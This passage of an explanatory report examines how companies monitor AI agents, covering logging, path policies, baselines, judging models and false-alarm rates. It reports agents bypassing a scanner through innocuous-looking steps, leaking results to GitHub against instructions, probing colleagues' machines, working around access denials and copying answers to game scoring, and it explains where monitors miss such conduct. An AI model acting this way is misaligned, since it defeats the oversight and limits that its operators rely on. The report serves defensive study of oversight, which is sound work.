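Many companies use the weaker arrangements for at least some agents. Baron found that 43% used shared or generic service accounts and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity, while 36% gave agents dedicated identities. Another 52% used the identity of an application or other workload. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and companies often use several of these arrangements at once.

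In the survey reported in Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 32% of respondents said they could tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The result is usually quoted as 68% of organisations being unable to clearly distinguish the two, and the press release's headline also omits "very", but the 68% includes anyone who chose a more moderate answer.

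In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, though only 25% strongly agreed. So attribution often seems possible with some work. That may be enough for an investigator, who can compare the payment log with the agent's log and ask the clerk what happened. But software that has to check the payment before it goes out needs the request itself, or something it can look up immediately, to show that an agent is acting and on which task.

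Tracing also fails if there is no record. CSO Online reports that some coding agents can overwrite their own session logs when someone replays an earlier session, which may erase the evidence of an incident. It recommends keeping copies in separate storage that nobody can alter. When agents do keep logs, there can be a lot to read. An employee typically produces 50 to 100 log events in two hours, and an agent can produce 10 to 20 times as many.

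Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, believes that existing tools solve much of this problem. Endpoint detection software, which CrowdStrike sells, records the programs that run on a computer, the files they touch, the network connections they make and the commands they start. An analyst can use these records to trace a suspicious connection back to the agent that caused it, even if the agent was using a person's account. A company can then apply stricter rules to a program when an agent is running it than when a person is.

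This works only on computers where the company can install the software, so it would not cover Baum's agent running inside a supplier's service. According to CSO Online, agents also often connect to other systems by routes that bypass conventional security tools. Still, the basic remedies, separate identities and protected logs, are well understood, but the surveys show that many companies have yet to apply them.

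### What counts as authorised behaviour

Even with a complete list of agents and a perfect log, someone would still have to judge whether each action was acceptable. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a scope violation as an agent going beyond its intended task, authority or access. In its example, a company wants a procurement agent to suggest vendors, but the agent emails one to request a quote. To recognise this as a violation, a reviewer has to know that the company did not want the agent to contact vendors.

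In the Zenity survey, 8% of respondents said agents never exceed their intended permissions, and 53% said it happens occasionally or sometimes. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". His description treats everyone who did not answer "never" as having routine violations, and the press release does not say how the remaining 39% answered. Some may have said "rarely" or "don't know". The answers also depend on what companies notice, and a company that has never written down what its agents should do has little basis for saying whether they exceeded it.

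In the Token Security survey, 59% of respondents reported clear documentation of their agents' purpose and 66% reported clear guardrails that define the agents' boundaries, so many companies have at least partly defined authorised behaviour. But documenting a purpose does not necessarily settle what an agent may do in each task. For example, "process approved invoices" does not specify whether the invoice agent may renew a subscription that has held up an invoice.

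More detailed rules seem to be less popular. In the survey of 1,100 reported by Help Net Security, most respondents thought restricting AI's access was more important than foreseeing every possible danger. But only about a quarter chose explicit definitions of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option. Nandakumara says this is because it is hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. Companies plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

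Even detailed rules about individual actions can miss a violation. *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (CIO.com, 2026), written by a security tester, describes an exercise with an IT support agent that could read support tickets, policy documents and a staff directory, and could draft replies but not send them. Starting from a routine access request, the agent pieced together within two hours a planned reorganisation that nobody involved had clearance to discuss. Every tool call complied with policy, every permission was set correctly, and the log recorded each step.

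To prevent this, the company would have needed a rule about what the agent may work out by combining documents, or a monitor that could judge the whole run. Neither a better inventory nor a separate identity for the agent would have prevented it. This is one tester's account of one exercise, but it shows a difficulty that the other premises do not. Companies know how to write "this agent may read the directory", but it is much less clear how to write "this agent may not infer a reorganisation" in a form that software can apply without also blocking ordinary support work.

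### Who responds when an agent goes wrong

The last premise is that nobody clearly owns the response. Baron asked who decides how agents authenticate and access systems. Security led these decisions in 28% of organisations, development or engineering in 21% and IT in 19%. Only 9% named the identity team, and another 9% said there was no clear owner. Help Net Security reports that when an agent takes an unintended action, 28% hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering and 18% business or product owners, while 15% are unsure.

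This distribution does not support Help Net Security's headline, which claims that at most companies nobody knows who owns agents' access. The headline goes further than Baron, who takes the distribution as evidence of fragmented ownership. If the security team owns agents at one company and the engineers own them at another, each company may have a clear owner. The more relevant figures are the 9% with no clear owner and the 15% who were unsure who would be responsible for a mistake, which are worrying but far from a majority.

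Ownership appears less clear when respondents are asked about individual agents. In the Zenity survey, only 15% said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision, though that figure covers all kinds of AI. A company may therefore have a department responsible for agents in general but no one responsible for a particular agent.

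Responding to the renewal would take knowledge from several people. The manager in accounts can say whether the company wanted the subscription. The security team can withdraw the agent's credential but may not know that doing so will delay month-end supplier payments. The engineers can explain what led the agent to renew. If the alert arrives at night and nobody has decided who may stop the agent, these people have to find each other before they can respond.

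Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved the use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it. In practice, he says, security ends up owning business decisions when nobody else is named. Forrester expects the head of security to be held accountable for agents' incidents in many companies, and calls this a personal risk. That would be awkward, because in the Cequence survey the chief information officer or chief technology officer usually signed off on agents and the head of security seldom did.

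Unclear ownership probably slows the response, but the surveys do not measure by how much. In the Zenity survey, 58% of respondents said that detecting and responding to an incident takes at least five hours. That time includes detection, so poor logs could account for much of it.

### The case that this is a familiar problem

Several security specialists think the debate overstates the novelty of agents. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. SC Media's *The real crisis* focuses on why a coding agent had the privileges to delete a startup's production database, as it reportedly did. Many people instead concluded from the incident that AI is too unpredictable for such systems.

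The surveys give this view considerable support. In Baron's results, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that agents at 52% of organisations at least sometimes inherit access intended for people or other systems. Nandakumara describes an agent as "a new identity with broad credentials and no role", something security teams have dealt with before. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, says in Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* that the risks appear within existing fields such as access control, data loss prevention and cloud security.

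Varun Badhwar, chief executive of Endor Labs, told CSO Online that a security finding costs $4,000 on average to deal with once software is running, compared with $40 while developers are still building it. He does not give a source for these figures, and they are more relevant to flaws in code than to decisions an agent makes only once it is running. Badhwar still wants monitoring as a safety net for whatever gets through.

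The sceptics are largely right about inventories, identities and ownership. Companies have had unlisted software, shared accounts and absent owners for decades and know how to handle them, even if agents make the work more urgent. Tighter access would also have prevented the reported loss of the database, but it would not have helped with the IT-support agent or the subscription renewal, because both agents used only the access their ordinary work required.

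Companies also have experience with misuse of legitimate access, as Gautam's comparison with insiders suggests. They already look for employees who download unusual files or pay invoices they should not. An employee's job usually changes slowly and resembles the work of colleagues, so the company has something to compare unusual behavior with, and it can ask the employee to explain. An agent, however, may get a different task every few minutes, and whether an action is acceptable can depend on that task and on what the agent has already read. The company has to judge the action from the record of the run, often in time to stop the next one.

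## How behavioural monitoring works

Behavioural monitoring judges an agent's actions and their order, not only its identity and permissions. Software records a run, links it to an agent, a person and a task, and judges whether anything is wrong. If so, it raises an alert, and a person then decides how urgent it is, finds out what happened and responds. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a company with incomplete logs will miss many problems even if its software is excellent at judging runs.

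### Recording the run

When the invoice agent renews the subscription, it leaves traces in at least four places. One is the harness, which exchanges text with the model. Another is a tool gateway, software between the agent and the systems it uses, which the payment request may pass through. The device running the agent can log its programs and network connections, and the payment system keeps its own record.

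| Recording point | What it shows about the renewal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model traffic | The task, the text about the lapsing subscription, and the payment the model proposed | Whether the payment took effect |
| Tool gateway | The request, with its vendor, amount and credential | Why the agent made it, and any call that bypasses the gateway |
| Device | The program that ran, the files it touched and the connection it opened | What the connection meant for the business |
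| Payment system | The completed payment, whichever route the request took | The task and the run behind it |

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company combines such records for Codex, its coding agent. Ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. Codex's logs can add the user's request, the results of tool calls, approval decisions, and the network connections that a policy allowed or refused.

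Monitoring can miss some of what an agent does when it writes and runs its own code. The harness may log a script as a single step even if the script makes 200 payments. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) suggests running such code in a closed environment that exposes each system call to the monitor, but describes connecting the environment to the monitor as an open engineering problem.

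Specialists differ on how much of an agent's reasoning to record. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework by three IBM employees, proposes logging the agent's goals, plans, intended tool calls and confidence, so that a deviation becomes visible before it does harm. Amr Ali of the AI-security company WitnessAI argues in IT Brew's *AI cyber threats require oversight, guidance* that reasoning has become hard to track and that tool calls are the easiest place to govern an agent. An investigator can use the agent's stated plan to decide what to check, then use its tool calls to establish what it did.

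Detailed logs also contain the data the company wants to protect. Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping the details of each verdict where auditors can easily read them, and storing the contents of each step under stricter access rules for investigations.

### Tying the run to an agent, a person and a task

The four records are much more useful if they share an identifier. OpenAI recommends a task token that links a task to the running agent and to whoever started it, and this token could serve as the identifier. If the payment request includes a task identifier, an analyst can start from an entry in the payment system, find the run that produced it, and see who started that run and what they asked for.

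Delegation can hide who authorised an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company monitors its coding agent, which can delegate work to helper agents. A helper receives its instructions where a person's request would normally appear, so a monitor that watches only the helper will treat the work as authorised by a person. If the invoice agent asked a purchasing agent to renew the subscription, the purchasing agent's log would show a routine order. Anthropic therefore checks the instructions when the main agent hands them over, while it is still clear that an agent wrote them. It also reviews the helper's full history of actions before the helper returns its results to the main agent.

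### Rules on single actions

The simplest way to judge a run is to test each action against a fixed rule. OpenAI's published example rules for Codex let it view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking and block all connections to pastebin.com, a text-sharing site. For the invoice agent, a rule might flag any payment above $10,000 or to an unlisted vendor. Such rules are fast, take little computing power, and always give the same answer for the same action.

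These rules resemble signature detection, an older method for detecting attacks on computers. As Axelsson (2000) describes it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, someone decides in advance what bad behaviour looks like. The method should catch known attacks and violations that are easy to put into a policy, but it has difficulty with anything new. The renewal, for example, would pass both of the invoice agent's rules.

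### Rules on sequences of actions

A monitor can detect many violations only by considering several actions together. Reading a customer database is harmless by itself, and so is sending an email, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking data. Kaptein and colleagues build their framework around such cases. They treat a run as a path, P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), in which each step s has a type, an input and an output. A step can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a handover to another agent, which then has its own path.

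A policy is a function that scores the agent's next action before the agent takes it:

π(A, P, s′, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, with its registered purpose and owner. P is the path so far, and s′ is the proposed action. Σ is a shared state that records facts about all the company's agents, such as which have read restricted data. The score is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who later enters the same inputs will get the same score.

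Ordinary access control is a special case of this function that depends only on the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 if not. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never email customer data", makes a bad action less likely, but it is not a policy in this sense because it does not evaluate the action when the agent proposes it.

Kaptein and colleagues illustrate the difference with a financial firm that has an information barrier, a rule that keeps confidential information in one part of the firm away from another. One agent works on the advisory side and another on the trading side. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. Access control returns 0 for both steps because each is permitted, but the trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, which the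 advisory agent would then hold alongside the restricted data. Under a path policy, the first step adds a tag to Σ showing that the agent has read data from one side of the barrier. When the agent then proposes an action involving the other side, the policy returns 1 because of the tag. If the agent had not read the deal data, the same request would have scored 0.

A similar rule could catch the invoice agent's renewal. The policy would return 1 for any payment unless the path already contains an approved invoice and a matching purchase order for the same vendor and amount. The renewal had no approved invoice, so the rule would flag it without needing a definition of a contract. The rule could still miss the renewal if the agent found last year's invoice and purchase order for the same subscription, unless it also checked that nobody had already paid that invoice.

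For most policies, a monitor can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole path at every step. These values might include whether a person has approved the action, how many steps the agent has taken, and the highest sensitivity rating of any data it has read. For a policy against leaks, the monitor can use the sensitivity rating to give a graded score. If the company rates data from 0 to 4 and the agent has read something rated 3, an email to an outsider scores 3/4, or 0.75.

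The framework combines the scores of separate policies with the formula v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ). Scores of 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, but this is true only if the violations are independent. If two policies react to the same email for much the same reason, the combined score will be too high. Many low scores can also produce a high one. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65. The paper acknowledges this second problem and recommends testing policies together before applying them.

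The scores are not yet real probabilities either. To check that actions scored 0.7 are violations 70% of the time, a company would need many runs that people had already judged, and Kaptein and colleagues say that not enough of this data exists. But many of the policies they propose return only 0 or 1, and those are useful without calibration. The larger difficulty is that somebody must think of the sequence in advance. A company would have had to foresee which combination of documents revealed the reorganisation to the IT support agent described earlier, and the same combination might be common in ordinary support work. Kaptein and both colleagues are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a product along these lines, and they present no experiments.

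### Comparison with a baseline

A monitor compares an agent's new behaviour with a baseline, which is a record of its usual behaviour. The invoice agent's baseline might cover the order in which it uses its tools, the number of steps in a run, and the vendors and amounts it pays. Suppose that in 5,000 earlier runs every payment followed an invoice, and a clerk always handled payments to the signing service. The agent's first payment to that service, with no invoice before it, would stand out even if nobody had written a rule about renewals.

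Axelsson calls this approach anomaly detection. It may catch new attacks and misuse of legitimate access that is hard to describe in a policy, but an attacker can gradually teach the system to accept bad behaviour as normal. Bad behaviour can also become part of the baseline without an attacker. If the invoice agent has been renewing subscriptions since its first week, the baseline will include renewals, and the monitor will not flag the next one.

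Unusual behaviour can also be acceptable. When the company starts buying from abroad, a strict monitor may flag every foreign invoice. Switching the agent to a new model may suddenly change its behaviour and make the old baseline misleading. For an agent with many different tasks, a single baseline will be so broad that few runs look unusual. Separate baselines for each kind of task would be narrower, but each would be based on fewer runs.

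Slow change is also hard to detect, because each run may differ only slightly from the one before. Kaptein and colleagues suggest tracking how an agent's violation scores are distributed over many runs, but they do not say how large a shift should matter. Khan and colleagues would instead compare the agent's current goals with its declared task. In their example, a healthcare agent assigned to summarise one patient's record starts querying the whole database. This comparison needs no history, so it works from an agent's first day, but it requires a clear statement of the task and a way to judge whether an action serves it.

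### A second model that reads the run

A language model can make that judgment. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to check actions before they take effect, so that a person doesn't have to approve them. The judging model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, which might persuade the judging model to make a bad decision, and the results of the tool calls, which may contain planted instructions.

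Anthropic tested giving the judge different inputs. Adding the prose and the results made it do worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The judge is instructed to treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the invoice agent were asked to process approved invoices and it paid to renew a subscription, a judge like this would have good reason to object. It might not object if the manager had also written "make sure nothing holds up the invoices." In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

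Checking every action carefully would take a lot of computation, so auto mode works in stages. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which users can review later. The judge makes a quick decision to allow or block each remaining action, with a bias towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the judge runs again on the same material and reasons before it answers.

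On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of acceptable actions, and the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the miss rate on real cases of overstepping from 6.6% to 17%. There were only 52 such cases, so 17% is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These are Anthropic's own figures for coding work, and a system that judges invoices might do better or worse.

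### How many alerts are real

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but most of the resulting alerts can still be false. Let p be the share of runs that are bad, D the detection rate (the share of bad runs that the monitor flags), and F the false-positive rate. The share of alerts that are real is then:

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the bad runs and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable ones. About 8% of these 1,089 alerts are real, so an analyst will read roughly eleven false alerts for every real one.

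A better detection rate hardly helps, because even if the monitor caught all 100 bad runs, only 9% of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or 90 false alerts. There are so many acceptable runs that even a small error rate among them can produce more alerts than all the bad runs do.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection more than 25 years ago, using a hypothetical small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Companies do not know what share of their agents' runs are bad, but whenever bad runs are rare, a monitor needs a very low false-alarm rate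 for most of its alarms to be real.

Axelsson also worried that operators who see too many false alarms will start to ignore them all. He had no experiments from computer security and relied on studies of people who supervise power stations and factories. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers related evidence from coding. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its agent, which regularly asked them to approve commands. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

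The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less at stake than usual, and Anthropic was promoting the automatic check. The drop within sessions is harder to attribute to these factors, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Reviewing approval requests is similar, though not identical, to reviewing alerts, because in both a person has to find a rare problem among many harmless cases.

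False-positive rates also depend on whether the monitor judges whole runs or single actions. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action would flag at least one action in about 18% of acceptable 50-action runs, if its errors are independent. That would be too many if an analyst had to review each flag. In auto mode, most flags go back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the work, so a false positive usually leads only to a retry. A person gets involved after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

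### From alert to response

When alerts go to people, someone has to rank them. OpenAI recommends judging an incident's severity by what changed, what is still active and how much harm remains possible. By that standard, a completed renewal is more urgent than one the payment system refused, even if the agent's behaviour was the same. Ranking by effect also helps with false alerts, because analysts can spend their time on the cases where a mistake would matter most.

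The next task is to find out what happened. In OpenAI's own process for Codex, software on the device first reports a suspicious event. An AI agent assisting the security team then examines Codex's logs, including the original request, the tool calls and their results, and any approvals. The team reviews the assisting agent's analysis and decides whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. This should make false alerts quicker to dismiss, but OpenAI does not report how often the assisting agent is wrong. If it wrongly clears a real problem, the team may give that alert too little attention.

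If the renewal turns out to be real, the company has to both stop the run and withdraw the agent's authority, because ending the task may leave a payment token valid, and withdrawing the token does not halt work already under way. Someone must then cancel the subscription if the vendor allows it, check whether the agent has made other commitments, and decide whether a new rule would catch similar renewals. OpenAI would let software carry out only limited containment steps agreed in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous cases to people.

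### Checking after, during or before an action

A company can check an agent's run after it has finished, while it is under way, or before each action. Checking afterwards is the easiest option, because the agent never has to wait and the monitor can read the whole run at once and take as long as it needs. It may also be the only choice for an agent that runs inside a supplier's service, since some suppliers provide logs but no way to intercept an action. However, the alerts come only after the agent has acted. A monitor that runs every night, for example, would flag a mistaken payment after the money had gone out.

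A monitor can also read the log while the agent continues to work. This works well for harm that builds up, such as the healthcare agent's repeated queries, because the company can stop the run partway through. It is less useful for a single large payment, which may go out before the monitor has checked it. If the monitor takes 30 seconds to check a payment and the agent makes one every 10 seconds, about three more payments will go out in the meantime.

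Judging a run as it unfolds can also take more computation. A model that rereads the full record after each of 40 steps processes 820 steps' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 40), about 20 times as much as a single reading at the end. Reusing earlier computation for text that has not changed reduces the load considerably, and auto mode does this between its two stages. Path policies that keep only a few running values avoid most of the extra computation.

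Only a check before the action can prevent the first bad payment. Microsoft (2026) describes such a check for agents built with its Copilot Studio, using an invented finance agent that processes every email sent to an invoice address. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the company's internal documents and email back the results. Before the search runs, Copilot Studio sends the proposed search, the results of earlier steps and details of the email to Defender, Microsoft's security software. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never reads the documents. Microsoft gives no detection or false-positive rates for this check.

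Customers can also connect another company's checker, which the agent calls before each tool call. The checker has one second to answer, which is enough for fixed rules and path policies but leaves little time for a model to reason about a long run. In a run with 40 tool calls, the checks could add as much as 40 seconds. That delay may not matter when processing invoices, but it would annoy someone waiting in a chat.

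The company must also decide what happens if the checker does not answer in time. In Microsoft's description of the feature, the agent proceeds if it receives no answer, so actions go ahead unchecked when the checker is overloaded. Documentation from Pangea, which supplies one such checker, says customers can choose whether to allow or block the action in that case. Kaptein and colleagues would block it by default wherever regulation requires a guarantee, although an outage would then stop every agent that depends on the checker.

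A company can check different actions at different times. It could hold each of the invoice agent's payments until a check has finished, watch the agent's outgoing emails during the run, and leave its purchase-order lookups for the nightly review.

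## What behavioural monitoring catches and what it misses

OpenAI uses a language model to review each run of the coding agents that its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as it stood in March. The model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the user's messages and the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results, looking for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes of the end of a run, it gives any suspicious case a category and a severity level and alerts staff, who investigate. Staff see only flagged runs, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

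Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real run reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming by an agent. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels, and some that nobody had reported.

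In one case an agent received the message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction before it settled on an approach that complied. OpenAI investigated and found that its own standing instructions had encouraged this behaviour. It rewrote them, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. This is good evidence that the monitor is useful, because it helped OpenAI find and address a fault in its own instructions.

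If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert for at most one run in 20,000, or about seven a day, few enough for a small team to investigate them all. But the number could be low either because there was little to find or because the monitor missed most problems.

### Why the results do not give a miss rate

OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. Calculating it requires the total number of unacceptable runs, including those nobody noticed, and OpenAI doesn't know that number.

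The employees' reports seem to offer a way around this, since people found those cases without the monitor's help and the monitor flagged them all. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK does not give. If there were only a few dozen, a monitor with a substantial miss rate could still flag every one by luck.

More reports would not solve the other problem, which is that employees report only what they notice. Suppose there were 200 bad runs, of which 100 were conspicuous, such as an agent deleting someone's files, and 100 were subtle. The monitor flags all the conspicuous runs and 20 of the subtle ones. Employees report 30 runs, all of them conspicuous. The monitor has flagged every run that employees reported, but it has missed 80 of the 200 bad runs, or 40%.

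People could instead read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. This would be slow if bad runs are rare. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 100,000 unflagged runs is bad, they would have to read about 300,000 and find nothing wrong.

An easier way to measure what a monitor misses is to create bad runs on purpose and count how many it catches. OpenAI did this in a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, and its latest monitor caught every attempt. OpenAI notes that the test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects. Anthropic could calculate its 17% miss rate for Claude Code's auto mode because it started with 52 known cases of overstepping. That rate is more informative than a count of alerts, but someone had to find the 52 cases first, so they may be more conspicuous than the average case of overstepping.

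Less than 0.1% of the traffic is not monitored at all, mostly runs in custom or local setups. With 20 million runs, 0.1% is 20,000, or 20 times the number of moderate alerts. These runs may also be riskier than average, because an engineer who builds an unusual environment for an agent may leave out some of the standard restrictions. OpenAI says it is working to close the gap.

### Watching a run that lasts for days

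A review 30 minutes after a run ends is of limited use if the run lasts for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When some OpenAI staff began using it in their ordinary work, it took unwanted actions that the company's tests before deployment had not captured, and the company paused access to it.

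Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model then got past it through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. The scanner missed this because it checked only single actions, but a monitor that read the whole run would have had plenty of evidence.

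OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions during a run. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on failures it had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

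Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught. The replays also involved the kind of failure that had prompted the new safeguards, so they show little about failures nobody has seen yet.

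Some of the misses may have been minor only by luck. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model had no good reason to explore its user's other machines or to try, unsuccessfully, to get into some of the user's colleagues' machines, but it did both. OpenAI's advice to rank incidents by their effects makes sense for an analyst deciding which alert to open first. It is less suitable for judging a monitor, because the next similar command might not time out.

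OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is limited evidence that the safeguards work, because OpenAI relies largely on them to detect circumvention. It made the first version of the monitoring deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt people less often, but does not say how many interruptions were unnecessary. The person who decides whether to resume after an interruption also wants the work finished, and so may dismiss a real alarm too quickly.

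### The renewal and the leak

The invoice agent's unauthorised renewal is relatively easy to catch through monitoring because all the evidence exists before the money leaves. A path policy that checks for an invoice could hold the payment. A judging model that is given the task could also hold it, unless it treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient, as auto mode's judge sometimes did.

If software checks only the payment request, the company will find out about the subscription renewal later, perhaps at the end of the month, when a clerk cannot match the payment to any invoice. A monitor like the one OpenAI described in March would find it sooner. If the agent processes a whole day's invoices in one run and renews the subscription in the first hour, the alert will arrive that evening, which may be soon enough if the vendor allows cancellations within two weeks.

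A leak of information is harder to undo, because the harm may be complete as soon as one person has read it. OpenAI, for example, asked its long-running model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results publicly on GitHub, and got past restrictions that should have prevented this.

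OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but several participants had already read it and used the technique. Six later record submissions cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. Claude had found the submission and built on it. The leaked training technique probably did little harm, but if customers' data had leaked, OpenAI could not have recalled it any more easily.

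The model took about an hour to find a way to publish. A monitor following the run would have had that hour to notice the attempts and pause the session, while a review after the run could only have reported the leak. Many leaks give no such warning. If the invoice agent emails one vendor's contract to another vendor, the first evidence is the tool call that causes the leak. A check before sending could prevent this, but only if it can identify which vendor the contract belongs to.

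### Change that becomes part of the baseline

Whether a monitor detects a gradual change over several weeks depends on which earlier period it uses for comparison. Suppose 2% of the invoice agent's payments lack a matching purchase order in the first week, and the share rises by half a percentage point every week. A monitor that compares each week with the week before, and raises an alert if the difference reaches two points, will never raise one, even though the share reaches 12% after 20 weeks. A monitor with the same threshold that compares each week with the first raises an alert after four weeks.

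de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulate a monitor with a fixed baseline. All three work at the AI research laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander. Their monitor compares how often agents take each kind of action with how often the institution expects them to, using this index:

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and log 2 when they do not overlap, so M₂ ranges from 1 for a perfect match to 0 for no overlap.

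Each simulated episode has eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. In the episodes with drift, the agents first change how often they take the permitted actions, and only later take the prohibited action more often. The researchers compared M₂ with a simpler monitor that watches only the prohibited action, and set both to raise false alarms in at most 5% of the episodes without drift. M₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before a visible violation, compared with 12 for the simpler monitor.

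The researchers designed the simulated drift to begin with harmless changes, which favours M₂, and they say the result does not show that M₂ is better in general. M₂ may have no advantage if an agent's behaviour goes wrong without a harmless phase first. The simulation does support using a fixed baseline when the early signs of drift are in behaviour that nobody has prohibited.

Even a large change in behaviour may barely move the index. An agent that used to refer 30% of invoices to a clerk and now refers only 10% has become much more independent, but if paying and referring are the only two actions, M₂ falls only from 1 to about 0.95. A company needs to know how much the index varies in normal weeks before it can choose a sensible threshold.

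When an agent's work changes for good reasons, someone has to decide whether its new behaviour is acceptable and reset the fixed baseline. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend that institutions keep the old baseline for auditors whenever they update it while the agent is in use. Without the old baseline, it would be hard to find out later whether the institution had approved a change or simply got used to it.

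### Correct access and a wrong result

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that their index can miss harm that leaves the monitored totals unchanged. The invoice agent could pay the usual number of invoices for the usual amounts and still pay some that it should not have paid.

For example, a vendor bills the company for 100 laptops but delivers only 80. The agent finds an approved purchase order for 100, confirms that the invoice matches, and pays. It has followed its instructions and used the correct tools in the correct order. The evidence of the mistake is in the warehouse's delivery record, which the agent never opened. That evidence does not exist yet if nobody has counted the laptops.

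A monitor that reads only the run cannot catch this, however well it interprets the agent's reasoning. The company could connect the monitor to the delivery records and hold the payment until someone has counted the goods, an old accounting control that would work equally well for a clerk. The Vietnamese bank's screening agent posed a similar problem. Its runs probably looked like ordinary searches that found no match, and the missed sanctions matches showed up only when its results were compared with the correct answers.

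Most companies already have ways to find wrong results, such as reconciling accounts, handling complaints and auditing samples of work. These checks usually come late, and they can miss cases where an agent cheated to get its result. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program. The agent gained access to the original and copied the answer, and the automatic scoring rewarded it for success. The result looked correct, and only the record of the run showed that the agent had cheated. A company therefore needs to check both results and runs, at least where it matters how the agent reached its answer.

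### Agents that discriminate only in total

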